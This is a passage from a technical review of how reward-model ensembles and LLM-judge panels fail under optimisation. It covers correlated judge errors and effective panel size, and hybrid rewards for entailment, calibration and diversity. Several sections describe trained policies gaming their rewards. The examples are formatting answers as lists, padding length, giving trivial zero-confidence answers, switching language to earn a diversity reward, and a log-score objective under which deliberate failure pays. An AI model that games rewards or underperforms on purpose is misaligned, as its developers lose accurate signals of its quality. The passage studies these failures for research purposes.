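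$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \frac{J\sigma^2 + J(J-1)\rho\sigma^2}{J^2} = \sigma^2\,\frac{1+(J-1)\rho}{J}$$

With $n$ independent judges the variance would be $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two expressions equal gives the *effective number of judges*:

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

This formula comes from survey statistics, where people from the same neighbourhood tend to give similar answers. Four judges with an error correlation of 0.5 count as 4/2.5, or 1.6, independent judges. As $J$ grows, the effective number approaches $1/\rho$, so adding more judges with this correlation can never raise it above 2.

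| Judges | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2 | 1.67 | 1.33 | 1.11 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.50 | 1.60 | 1.18 |
| 9 | 9 | 3.46 | 1.80 | 1.22 |
| 32 | 32 | 4.44 | 1.94 | 1.24 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 5 | 2 | 1.25 |

Correlated errors also reduce the benefit of averaging. Averaging four judges with independent errors raises the real share of a reward gain from 50% to 80%, as shown earlier. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging four judges raises it to only 62%, and adding more judges cannot raise it above 67%.

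The correlation here is between the judges' errors. Two accurate judges will give similar scores because both track quality, and that agreement does no harm.

### The first ensembles of reward models

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) adapted Gao and colleagues' experiment to test ensembles. A 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold reward and labelled pairs of answers. Five much smaller reward models, usually with 44 million parameters, learned from those labels and provided the proxy reward. The five trained on the same data and differed only in their random seed, which changed the starting values of the final scoring layer and the order of the data. Human labellers often disagree, so in some runs Coste and colleagues flipped 25% of the labels at random.

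They compared three ways of merging the scores $R_1, \ldots, R_k$:

$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i R_i \qquad R_{\text{worst}} = \min_i R_i \qquad R_{\text{unc}} = R_{\text{mean}} - \kappa\,\mathrm{Var}(R_1,\ldots,R_k)$$

The last rule, uncertainty weighting, penalises answers on which the models disagree, and $\kappa$ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose all five models give answer X a score of 1. Four of them give answer Y 0.5, and the fifth mistakenly gives it 4.5. Y has the higher mean, 1.3, so averaging picks Y because of one model's error. The worst-case rule gives Y 0.5 and uncertainty weighting with $\kappa = 0.5$ gives it 0.02, so both rank X higher. But if all five models mistakenly gave Y 4.5, Y would win under every rule.

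In best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, ensembles raised the final gold reward by about 30% over single reward models, and by about 75% when a quarter of the labels were wrong. With the wrong labels, averaging the scores still led to overoptimisation, while the other two rules for combining them did not. The 75% figure overstates the improvement, because in the same runs the ensemble's answer had a higher gold reward than a single model's on only about 58% of prompts, with almost no difference between the three rules.

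In PPO training without a KL penalty, the worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules reduced overoptimisation but didn't stop it. Adding a penalty of 0.01 stopped it with no noticeable loss of gold reward. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which held back the gold reward considerably. So the ensemble let the policy move further from the reference model before the proxy became misleading.

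With noisy labels, disagreement among the five models grew during training by a factor of about 2.5 when the policy trained on their mean, but by only about 20% with a penalty on disagreement. The larger increase suggests that the policy was finding answers that only some of the models overrated, which is the kind of error an ensemble can catch.

The design favoured ensembles in one respect, because the labels had no consistent bias. Each label was either the gold model's choice or a random flip of it. By contrast, if human labellers consistently prefer long answers, every reward model trained on their choices can learn the same preference.

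Ensembles also multiply the compute needed for scoring. Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, instead trained one reward model with several internal parts and then merged them into a single ordinary network. With a 1.1-billion-parameter base model, PPO using the merged model generally reached higher gold rewards than PPO using four-member ensembles under any of the three rules. The gold reward still declined after peaking.

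### Different pretraining, different mistakes

Reward models that differ only in their fine-tuning seed start from the same pretrained model. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested whether this matters. The Google team pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, using different random seeds. They then fine-tuned each one five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size.

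The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test comparisons. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest ones averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two reward models with different pretraining each chose the best of 16 summaries, they disagreed more than half the time. Models with the same pretraining as the one choosing also tended to overrate its pick, while those with different pretraining scored it much lower.

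A plausible explanation is that the preference data don't determine how to score unfamiliar answers, so a reward model's scores for them depend heavily on its pretraining. Changing the fine-tuning seed would then vary the model's errors only a little, and changing the pretraining seed would vary them more. In best-of-n selection of Reddit summaries, the summaries chosen by a single large reward model were better than those of the original policy 85.3% of the time. Averaging five models with the same pretraining raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five with different pretraining raised it to 90%.

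The grader behind those percentages was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, so it may have made some of the same errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using PaLM 2, a language model that had not been trained on those data, as the grader. PaLM 2 also favoured ensembles whose members had different pretraining for summaries, but its ratings of helpful dialogue replies chosen by best-of-n selection did not differ significantly between the two kinds of ensemble. Both kinds beat single models on both tasks.

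The choice of merging rule mattered less here than in Coste and colleagues' noisy best-of-n runs, and the plain mean was usually at or near the top. Using the minimum also takes some care because Bradley–Terry rewards have no natural zero. One model might score every answer to a prompt ten points higher than the others do, and so never determine the minimum. To prevent this, Eisenstein and colleagues added a term to the reward models' training that pulls the sum of the two rewards in each pair towards zero.

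Even when the members of an ensemble had different pretraining, they all shared some failures. When the team trained a policy for helpfulness, the share of its answers written as lists rose to roughly 50%, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data. Training for summary quality doubled the length of the summaries and the amount of text they copied from the post. Training for factual accuracy made summaries shorter and removed many of their numbers.

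Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier evidence that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near borderline cases but underestimate it far from their training data. Reinforcement learning can push a policy towards answers unlike that data, where all the models may extrapolate in the same wrong way. If they do, penalising disagreement doesn't help, because there is little disagreement to penalise.

### Why agreement proves little

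Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out exactly which errors survive averaging. In the simplest case, each judge's error is $e_j = c + u_j$, where $c$ is the *shared error* that all judges make on an answer and $u_j$ is judge $j$'s own error, independent of the rest. Let $D$ be the disagreement, meaning the variance of the judges' scores around their mean. Then

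$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J} \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}[D] = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u)$$

For four judges with $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $\rho = 0.5$, $c$ and $u_j$ each have variance 0.5. The average score has error variance 0.625, of which 0.5 comes from the shared error, and the expected disagreement is 0.375. If the variance of the shared error rose from 0.5 to 5, the average would become far less accurate, but the expected disagreement would still be 0.375.

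The scores alone can't separate an answer's true quality from an error that all the judges share. Each score is $q + c + u_j$, where $q$ is the answer's true quality, $c$ is the shared error and $u_j$ is judge $j$'s own error. If we replace $q$ with $q + h$ and $c$ with $c - h$, where $h$ is any quantity that varies between answers and averages zero, the true qualities change but every score stays the same, and so does every statistic calculated from the scores. For example, if four judges all give 2 points to an answer with an invented citation, it may deserve 2, or it may deserve 0 and all four may be overrating it. Adding judges who share the error doesn't settle which is true; that takes outside evidence, such as a human check or a verifier, or an assumption about how the errors arise.

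Outside evidence can also be wrong, since researchers often treat a stronger model's score as the truth. If that model has independent errors with variance $\tau^2$, every judge appears to have an extra shared error with that variance. In one of Afrin and Shihab's simulations, the average score had a true error variance of 0.625, but comparing it with a reference whose errors had a variance of 1 gave an estimate of 1.626.

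Using two references whose errors are independent of each other removes this distortion, and gave an estimate of 0.623 in the simulation. Independence is much harder to establish for real models. When Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families on open-ended prompts, the rank correlation between the models' scores was −0.21. The models tended to rank the answers in opposite orders, so they can't both have been good measures of quality.

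### Searching harder finds larger errors

Selecting for high scores also selects for errors. Afrin and Shihab work out how much for best-of-n selection, writing $K$ for the number of answers. They assume that large errors are at least as rare as under a normal distribution with variance $v$, where $v$ refers to the average of the judges' errors. Leaving aside any constant that the judges add to every answer to a prompt, the ensemble overrates the answer it picks by an expected amount of at most

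$$\sqrt{2v\log K}$$

The expected loss of true quality, compared with the best of the $K$ answers, is at most twice this. The square root of the logarithm appears because the largest of $K$ independent normal errors grows at about that rate.

With $K = 32$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$, the limit is 2.63 for one judge and 2.08 for four judges with a correlation of 0.5. An unlimited number of such judges would only reduce it to 1.86. Averaging also allows a search over more answers before the limit reaches 2.63. That happens at 32 answers with one judge, 256 with the four correlated judges, 1,024 with unlimited judges at the same correlation, and about a million with four independent judges.

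These limits are loose. In Afrin and Shihab's simulations, the average overrating never exceeded 56% of its limit, and the average loss of quality never exceeded 12% of its limit. The limits also apply when the search adapts to earlier scores, but only if the errors still average zero given everything the search has already found. Reinforcement learning can break this condition by moving the policy towards answers that all the judges overrate, as may have happened with the lists. The result therefore applies more to best-of-$K$ selection than to training.

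### How many judges is a panel worth?

Afrin and Shihab estimated the effective number of independent judges among four real reward models from three model families. It was 1.56 on answers from one small language model and 1.49 on answers from another. They treated a fifth reward model's scores as the truth, so these figures may exaggerate how much error the four share.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used a firmer standard of truth, counting an answer as an error if it differed from the majority label of 100 people. The nine judges came from seven model families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In two of the three datasets with these labels, the judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, AlphaNLI, they chose which of two explanations fits a story better. Kohli also tested them on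 RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two responses. The last column below gives the accuracy that a majority vote would reach if the judges' errors were independent, allowing for some questions being harder than others.

| Dataset | Effective number of judges | Majority vote | Best single judge | Vote if errors were independent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
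| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On MNLI, the average correlation between judges' errors was 0.39, so any number of similar judges would be equivalent to at most about 2.6 independent ones. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9% of the time.

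Choosing judges from different companies helped little. The two judges with the most similar errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, come from different companies, and their errors had a correlation of 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number to 1.93. Asking the judges to reason step by step also made their errors more alike. Kohli also tried weighting each judge's vote by its estimated reliability. The stable methods for doing this closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual vote and the prediction for judges with independent errors.

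The comparison with the best single judge slightly favors that judge. Identifying the best judge requires correct answers, which a developer may not have, and the best judge on one dataset may not be the best on another. Some of the "errors" are also reasonable answers to ambiguous questions, though the effective number was still only 2.67 on questions where at least 80% of people agreed. The judges date from 2024 and 2025, and all four tasks involve choosing from a short list, so the figures may not apply to newer models or to scoring long answers.

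A panel can help even when its effective number is low. *SynthAVE* (2026), which uses judges to validate labels for online shopping data, found that 21 judge configurations counted as about 2.6 effective judges, yet the panel outperformed every individual judge. By the formula, averaging that many removes about 60% of a single judge's error variance. The average error correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a new model was more useful than adding another prompt for the same model. The gap between the two correlations was much larger than the one Kohli found.

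*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) extended the panel to 32 judges on the same three human-labelled collections. By Kohli's method of counting errors, the 32 judges were worth between 1.97 and 2.23. But when used to estimate how human opinion divides on a question, the panel's votes were about as accurate as labels from 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people.

Li and colleagues also tried to improve panels of five or seven judges by starting with the most accurate judges and replacing at most two with weaker judges whose errors were less similar to the rest. This raised a measure of the panels' diversity by 25–56%, but raised their accuracy by only 0.1–1.1 percentage points. Still, reducing the correlation between judges can help more than adding judges. Kohli calculates that lowering it from 0.39 to 0.20 would make the nine judges equivalent to 3.5 independent ones,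 more than any number of judges could reach at the original correlation.

### Do better scores lead to better answers?

A more accurate score is useful only if it changes which answers are chosen. In Afrin and Shihab's test with four reward models, two small language models each wrote 32 answers per prompt. Using four reward models instead of one reduced the overrating of the chosen answer by 33% for one language model and 46% for the other. The quality gap between the chosen answer and the best available one shrank by only 10% and 16%. These figures compare a single reward model with a single panel, so part of the difference may come from which models were in the panel.

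A second experiment avoided that problem by testing every combination of five reward models. A 360-million-parameter language model wrote 32 solutions to each of 320 school maths problems, 120 of which formed the test set. The experiment measured each solution's true quality by checking its final answer exactly. The average of all five reward models picked a correct solution for about three more problems per 100 than single reward models did (a gain of 0.028). The 95% interval runs from 0.003 to 0.058, so the gain could be almost nothing or twice as large.

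No other way of merging the scores clearly beat the plain mean. The mean picked a correct answer for 12 of the 120 test problems. Taking the minimum score, penalizing disagreement, and weighting the reward models based on their error correlations each got 13. A more complex statistical method got 11, and the reward model that had looked best on separate data got 9. The experiment couldn't have detected a modest advantage for any rule. At least one of the 32 answers was correct for 44 of the problems, so the mean picked a wrong answer for most of the problems where a correct one was available.

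This evidence is narrow because it covers a single maths task and a very small language model whose answers were correct only 3% of the time, and because the reward models selected answers rather than training a policy. Afrin and Shihab also tried to derive a guaranteed limit on the error for this task from their theory. With 80 pairs of answers, the limit was no tighter than the range of possible scores, and they estimate that a useful one would need around 100,000 pairs.

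### Training on an ensemble

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, study KL-penalised training with an ensemble of reward models, which they treat as independent draws from one training procedure. Let $\bar r$ be the average reward an answer would get over all possible runs of that procedure. They prove that, as the ensemble grows, the gold reward of the best policy for the ensemble's mean approaches the gold reward of the best policy for $\bar r$. The gap shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of reward models.

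If $\bar r$ equals the gold reward, training on a large ensemble is therefore almost as good as training on the gold reward. If the procedure is biased, the ensemble converges to the biased result. If it overrates answer C on average, as the reward did in the earlier example, training on even a very large ensemble at $\beta = 0.5$ makes the policy worse than the untrained model.

A developer can't use the theorem to decide how many reward models to train, because the constant in front of $1/\sqrt{n}$ can grow exponentially as the KL penalty weakens. With rewards between −2 and 2, Monteiro Paes and colleagues' worst-case value for the constant is about 55 at $\beta = 1$ and about 6,000 at $\beta = 0.5$. They did not test ensembles experimentally.

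In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) did train on a panel of judges. They used GRPO to teach two models (7 and 8 billion parameters) to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer earned 1 if the judge accepted it and 0 if not, while "I don't know" earned 0.5. The judges had no answer key, and Yue and Vance made them strict enough to accept only 35% of the untrained model's answers.

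The training questions included twelve about capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, that the 8-billion-parameter model already answered correctly. One strict judge rejected eleven of those answers. After training, the model refused to answer 98% of new questions of this kind that it had answered correctly before. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right capital for 94% of the questions it had refused, so training had not erased most of this knowledge.

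A majority vote of five judges, set to the same strictness, did little better. It rejected ten or eleven of the twelve correct answers, and the trained models refused to answer 85% and 95% of the questions about former capitals that they could answer before training. The vote couldn't correct the mistake because the judges tended to reject the same correct answers. In a comparison of four judges, when one rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76–88% of the time.

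Errors without a pattern did much less damage. Yue and Vance built a grader that accepted an arbitrary 35% of wrong answers. The models learned to give those wrong answers to the training questions, but on new questions the grader accepted their wrong answers only about as often as chance would predict. So in this experiment, the errors that averaging removes best also spread least to new questions. This may not hold for errors about style, since a grader that rewarded length made answers to new questions longer in all eight runs.

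### Qualities that no judge measures

Averaging can reduce the errors that judges don't share, but it adds no information about a quality that none of them measures, such as clarity in the example of the ten reward models. In a real case, Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models scored whether a summary agreed with its source, and the trained policy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers. The scores may still have been accurate, since a summary that makes fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong. Averaging more judges of factual accuracy with completely independent errors would bring the score closer to each summary's true accuracy, but a summary that left out every figure could still get full marks. To keep the figures, the developer would need a signal that scores how much important detail a summary preserves.

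## Does adding a signal for the neglected quality help?

Adding a training signal for important detail could still make a summary model worse in some other way, or the original signal alone might have done just as well. To find out, researchers need to run the same training with each signal alone and with both together, and measure the neglected quality in every run, preferably with a measure that training didn't use. Few published experiments meet all these conditions.

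### Explanations that prove the answer

Bao, Denny and colleagues (2026), in *RLearner-LLM*, say that their method overcomes the alignment tax, which in this case is a loss of fluency. They train models to explain the answers to multiple-choice questions that students wrote on PeerWise, a learning platform. A good explanation should show why the answer is right and read well. They say that human and AI judges favour long, polished text over sound logic, and that training on a measure of logic alone produces "short, repetitive snippets".

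Their logic signal is an *entailment score*, a small classifier's estimate of the probability that the explanation implies the correct option. The other signal is a rating from 1 to 5 by a 7-billion-parameter grading model, which Bao and colleagues call a verifier. Let $s$ be the entailment score and $g$ the rating, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. They combine the two either by adding or by multiplying:

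$$H_A = 0.5\,s + 0.5\,g \qquad\qquad H_M = \big(0.7\,s \times 0.3\,g - \text{length penalty}\big) \times \mathbf{1}[\text{coverage} \ge 0.5]$$

The length penalty is small, about 0.002 for every 100 words. Coverage measures how much of the correct option's text the explanation includes, and the last factor sets the score to zero if coverage is below 0.5. Because the weights 0.7 and 0.3 are part of a product, they multiply every score by 0.21 and don't favour entailment.

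For each of 500 questions, the model wrote several explanations, usually three. Any two whose combined scores differed by at least 0.05 became a DPO pair. Suppose explanation X has an entailment score of 0.9 and a rating of 2, so $g = 0.25$, while Y has an entailment score of 0.5 and a rating of 3, so $g = 0.5$. The additive formula gives X 0.575 and Y 0.500, so X becomes the chosen answer. The multiplicative formula, leaving out the length penalty, gives X 0.047 and Y 0.053. These scores differ by less than 0.05, so the pair is dropped.

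Bao and colleagues write that every chosen explanation beats its rejected partner on both signals, but X has a lower rating than Y. Multiplying the signals doesn't guarantee this, since a big enough lead in entailment makes up for a lower rating. In the training pairs, the chosen explanations had 17 to 18 times the entailment of the rejected ones and almost the same ratings, so the training mostly pushed towards entailment.

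They tested three models on five sets of 100 questions. Each cell below gives the average entailment score before and after training. The "before" models had already learned to imitate student explanations.

| Subject | LLaMA-2-13B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma 4 E4B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cardiff Biology | 0.056 → 0.321 | 0.196 → 0.182 | 0.212 → 0.351 |
| Sydney Biology | 0.054 → 0.356 | 0.174 → 0.228 | 0.247 → 0.231 |
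| Auckland Law | 0.270 → 0.323 | 0.319 → 0.230 | 0.391 → 0.438 |
| UK Medicine, year 1 | 0.086 → 0.425 | 0.246 → 0.210 | 0.296 → 0.391 |
| UK Medicine, year 2 | 0.232 → 0.389 | 0.163 → 0.201 | 0.160 → 0.389 |

Entailment rose in 11 of the 15 cells, more than sixfold in one of them. Bao and colleagues used the same classifier to choose the training pairs and to produce these scores, which they acknowledge as a risk. Even if the scores are accurate, the table only compares hybrid training with no preference training, so it can't show what the second signal added.

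### Did the second signal make the difference?

Bao and colleagues report one run trained on entailment alone, using Qwen3-8B on Cardiff Biology. They also report a grader-only run and both hybrid versions for the same model and subject, so comparing these runs is the best way to test the claim.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Entailment on Cardiff Biology |
| --- | --- |
| None (starting model) | 0.1959 |
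| Entailment only | 0.1419 |
| Grader only | 0.1368 |
| Additive, pairs from one subject | 0.1411 |
| Additive, pairs from several subjects | 0.1386 |
| Multiplicative, pairs from one subject | 0.1863 |
| Multiplicative, pairs from several subjects | 0.1820 |

Only the multiplicative hybrid beats both single signals here, although the paper reports that both hybrids do. The additive version scores slightly below entailment alone. The multiplicative version also includes the coverage requirement and the length penalty, and no run adds those two to entailment without the grader, so the grader may have contributed nothing.

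All six trained versions also score below the starting model. Entailment-only training was supposed to show what happens when a model optimises too hard for logic, but in this run it lowered the logic score. That looks more like failed training than an alignment tax.

On LLaMA-2-13B, training on the grader alone, with no entailment signal, raised entailment on Cardiff Biology from 0.0555 to 0.2969. The additive hybrid reached 0.3209, so the grader alone achieved 91% of the hybrid's gain. With 100 test questions, the standard error of an average near 0.3 could be as large as 0.046, about twice the 0.024 difference between the two. The multiplicative hybrid did better on Cardiff Biology, at 0.3859, but on Sydney Biology it scored about the same as the grader alone (0.2797 against 0.2774).

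The grader-only runs also contradict the explanation of why a hybrid is needed. Bao and colleagues expected the grader to encourage long-winded text. Instead, the LLaMA model became more concise, and its time to write an explanation fell from 20 seconds to about 6. The grader's score also fell, from 3.20 to 3.05, although raising it was the training's only goal.

Neither the main paper nor its appendices report a measure of fluency for the entailment-only run. The repetitive snippets that the hybrid is supposed to prevent may well be real, but the paper doesn't count them. It does count repetition in the LLaMA starting model, where between 44% and 80% of explanations repeated some sequence of six words. Doing the same count after each kind of training would have been an easy way to test whether the hybrid reduces repetition.

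The closest substitute for a fluency score is the grader's rating, which was used in training and is called a "question rating score" in the grader's prompt. After hybrid training, this rating rose in all five subjects for Qwen3-8B. It fell by 0.12 to 0.36 points in four of the five for LLaMA-2, and very slightly in all five for Gemma. Entailment and the rating both rose in only three of the 15 model-subject pairs. In eight pairs, entailment rose and the rating fell, which would be consistent with a tax on fluency if the rating measured fluency.

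The best outside evidence comes from using GPT-4o-mini, which was not used in the training, as a judge. It preferred the trained Qwen model's explanations to the starting model's in 95 of 100 comparisons, but it also preferred its own explanations to the trained model's in 95 of 100. Bao and colleagues attribute the second result to a bias towards length. They may be right, but if length affects the judge's choices that much, the first result is weak evidence too. The judge also never compared the hybrid with a model trained on a single signal.

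Some of the improvement is probably real. Qwen's coverage of the correct option rose by 8 to 29 percentage points, and Gemma's entailment gains on both biology sets were large after stricter filtering of the questions. But these experiments don't show that the second signal caused the gains, or that it preserved any fluency.

### Why accuracy and calibration need not conflict

If a model gets 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, guessing never lowers its score. Expressing doubt doesn't improve its score either, since a hesitant wrong answer gets the same 0 as a confident one. This scoring neglects *calibration*, which means, for example, that about 70% of the answers a model gives with 70% confidence should be right.

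Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, ask the model to state a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1 after its answer, and add a term for it. With $c = 1$ for a right answer and $c = 0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

The squared term is the Brier score, which forecasters use to grade predictions. The reward for a right answer is 1 at full confidence and 0.75 at 50%. For a wrong answer, it is −1 at full confidence, −0.25 at 50%, and 0 at zero confidence.

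That last case looks like a loophole. A model could give an obviously wrong answer, state zero confidence and be perfectly calibrated. Whether this pays depends on what an honest attempt would earn. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - \big[p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2\big] = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (p-q)^2$$

The last term is zero when $q = p$ and lowers the reward otherwise, so the model does best by stating the true probability as its confidence. The expected reward is then $p^2$, which increases with $p$, so the model should still give the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average, one with a 30% chance earns 0.09, and a deliberately wrong one earns 0.

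The calibration term changes how much the expected reward rises when the model improves. Raising the chance of a right answer from 10% to 20% adds only 0.03, compared with 0.10 under the plain correctness reward, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds 0.17. So the incentive to improve is weaker on hard questions, though a higher chance of a right answer always raises the expected reward.

The result also depends on the weights. If the calibration term counts double, the expected reward at the best confidence becomes $2p^2 - p$, which is negative when the chance of being right is below 50%. In those cases, the model would do better to answer wrongly on purpose. This problem arises whenever the calibration term has more weight than the correctness term.

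Some other calibration scores fail at any weight. The logarithmic score rewards a right answer with $\log q$ and a wrong one with $\log(1-q)$. Stating $q = p$ is again the best choice, but the total expected reward is now

$$p + p\log p + (1-p)\log(1-p)$$

A surely wrong answer scores 0, while an answer with a 50% chance of being correct scores $0.5 - 0.69 = -0.19$. Deliberately failing scores higher than any honest attempt with less than about a 65% chance of success, because the logarithmic penalty has no limit. Giving correctness a larger weight shrinks the range of probabilities where a less likely answer scores higher, but no finite weight removes it.

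Damani and colleagues showed this with a small prediction task that a model could decline by giving an invalid answer. With the logarithmic score, the model learned to decline almost every time and its accuracy was zero, compared with 34% with the Brier score. On real questions, the model trained with the logarithmic score didn't collapse and reached 59.5% accuracy, so a model won't necessarily learn to fail when its training objective gives it an incentive to.

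### Accuracy and calibration after training

The main experiment used GRPO without a KL penalty to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. Damani and colleagues removed one or both of the needed paragraphs from two thirds of the questions so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. Calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, after grouping answers by confidence.

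| Reward | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six other datasets | Calibration error, six other datasets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Calibration only | 0% | 0.00 | 0% | 0.00 |
| Both | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

This study provides much stronger evidence than the entailment study. It includes both single-signal runs, checks correctness against an answer key, and tests on six other datasets that were not used in training. Training on correctness alone raised calibration error on those datasets from 0.40 to 0.46, while adding the second signal lowered it to 0.21. On HotpotQA, the correctness-only model was 63% accurate with a calibration error of 0.37, as one would expect from a model that claims to be certain almost every time.

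The calibration-only run started from the model that correctness training had produced. As the formula predicts, the model soon gave empty or trivial answers with zero confidence. It was perfectly calibrated but had lost all its accuracy, so the alignment tax was about as large as possible.

The hybrid model also wrote an analysis of its doubts before stating its confidence, so part of the improvement might have come from the prompt. Damani and colleagues tested this by asking the correctness-only model for the same analysis, which lowered its HotpotQA error only from 0.37 to 0.34. The hybrid model had an error of 0.09 without the analysis, so most of the benefit came from the reward.

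Adding the calibration signal may slightly reduce accuracy. Correctness-only training gave higher accuracy on the trained task in all four comparisons, by 0.9 points here, 0.9 with Qwen3-8B, 0.4 with OLMo-2-7B and 0.2 with the original model trained on maths. With 1,000 test questions, the standard error of one HotpotQA accuracy figure is about 1.5 points, so none of these gaps is strong evidence by itself. Calibration improved in every comparison, though with Qwen3-8B the calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.36 to 0.23.

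One variant did have a serious side effect. Damani and colleagues had a model imitate 500 written analyses of uncertainty before the maths training. This gave the best calibration, but accuracy on non-maths datasets was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% without the imitation stage. They found that the model often worked out the right answer and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a warning about this to the prompt raised accuracy to 49.8%, so most of the drop was due to misuse of the answer field rather than lost knowledge.

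### Rewarding answers that differ

Preference training tends to make a model's answers more alike, which is a drawback for brainstorming or fiction. A reward for quality scores each answer separately, so it has no way to favour variety. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, multiply the quality reward by a score for how different an answer is from the rest of its GRPO group:

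$$r_{\text{both}}(x, y_i) = r(x, y_i) \times \frac{\text{number of other answers that differ in meaning from } y_i}{\text{number of other answers}}$$

A classifier checks whether two answers have the same meaning. If two of four jokes about programming use the same pun, each of those two differs from only two of the other three, so it keeps 2/3 of its quality reward. The other two jokes keep all of theirs.

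They trained Llama-3.1-8B on 10,000 real user prompts, using a reward model for quality. Their method also leaves out the division by the standard deviation when calculating advantages, because that division can magnify noise. Comparing it with ordinary GRPO therefore changes two things at once, but they also ran the other combinations.

| Reward | Division by standard deviation | AlpacaEval win rate | Arena-Hard, creative writing | Distinct answers |
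| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting model) | – | 31.9 | 7.1 | 5.28 |
| Quality only | Yes | 48.7 | 61.1 | 2.08 |
| Quality only | No | 52.6 | 68.1 | 2.28 |
| Quality × diversity | Yes | 51.6 | 69.7 | 3.35 |
| Quality × diversity | No | 55.2 | 68.8 | 5.49 |

AlpacaEval, like Arena-Hard, measures win rate with GPT-4o as the judge. The last column comes from NoveltyBench, which counts how many answers to the same prompt differ in meaning.

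Quality-only training cut the number of distinct answers by more than half, and adding the diversity reward restored it. Leaving out the division alone barely affected diversity, so the recovery came from the diversity reward. The full method also improves quality, beating ordinary GRPO by 6.4 points on AlpacaEval, but 3.8 of those points come from leaving out the division. The diversity reward itself adds between 2.6 and 2.9 points. On Arena-Hard's creative prompts, leaving out the division accounts for nearly all of the improvement.

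The diversity measure isn't independent of training, because Li and colleagues trained their classifier on human annotations from NoveltyBench, the same source as the test. On held-out pairs, the classifier agreed with people only 78% of the time. A policy could have learned to produce differences that both the classifier and the benchmark count but a reader wouldn't. One of the printed examples suggests a related problem. A user asks for one place to buy a leather wallet, without the reasoning. Before training, the 70-billion-parameter Llama answers "Amazon" all four times. After training, the answers are Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again, each with several lines of the reasoning the user had declined.

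Quality may also have dropped on other kinds of requests. On Arena-Hard's hard prompts, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 33.9 with quality-only training and 31.1 with the full method. The confidence intervals overlap, so the difference could be due to chance.

Maths gives a better test, because an answer key replaces the judge. The quality reward was 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one, so after multiplying by diversity, an unusual wrong solution still gets nothing. The diversity factor also gives GRPO something to learn from a group in which every solution is right, because the rarer methods get more reward. The next table shows the chance that Qwen3-4B solves a competition problem in one attempt, and the chance that at least one of 128 attempts succeeds.

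| Reward | One attempt | Any of 128 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting model) | 14.3% | 50.2% |
| Correctness only | 23.4% | 53.4% |
| Correctness × different wording | 22.5% | 54.5% |
| Correctness × different meaning | 26.9% | 61.0% |

Correctness-only training didn't reduce the chance of success in 128 attempts, so there was no alignment tax on this measure. The diversity reward still improved success rates for both one attempt and 128 attempts, by 1.9 and 10.2 points respectively with a 14-billion-parameter model. This is probably because a policy that keeps trying different methods during training finds more that work.

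Adding a poor measure of the neglected quality gives the policy another reward to exploit, as the row for wording shows. That version rewarded four-word sequences that appeared in no other solution. The policy often earned the reward by switching to another language or adding remarks about how hard the problem was, and its accuracy ended up slightly lower than with no diversity reward.

Li and colleagues also tried adding the two rewards, after putting them on the same scale. The sum did about as well as the product on most tests, with 5.23 distinct answers and an AlpacaEval win rate of 53.2.

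### Checklists, overall scores and code

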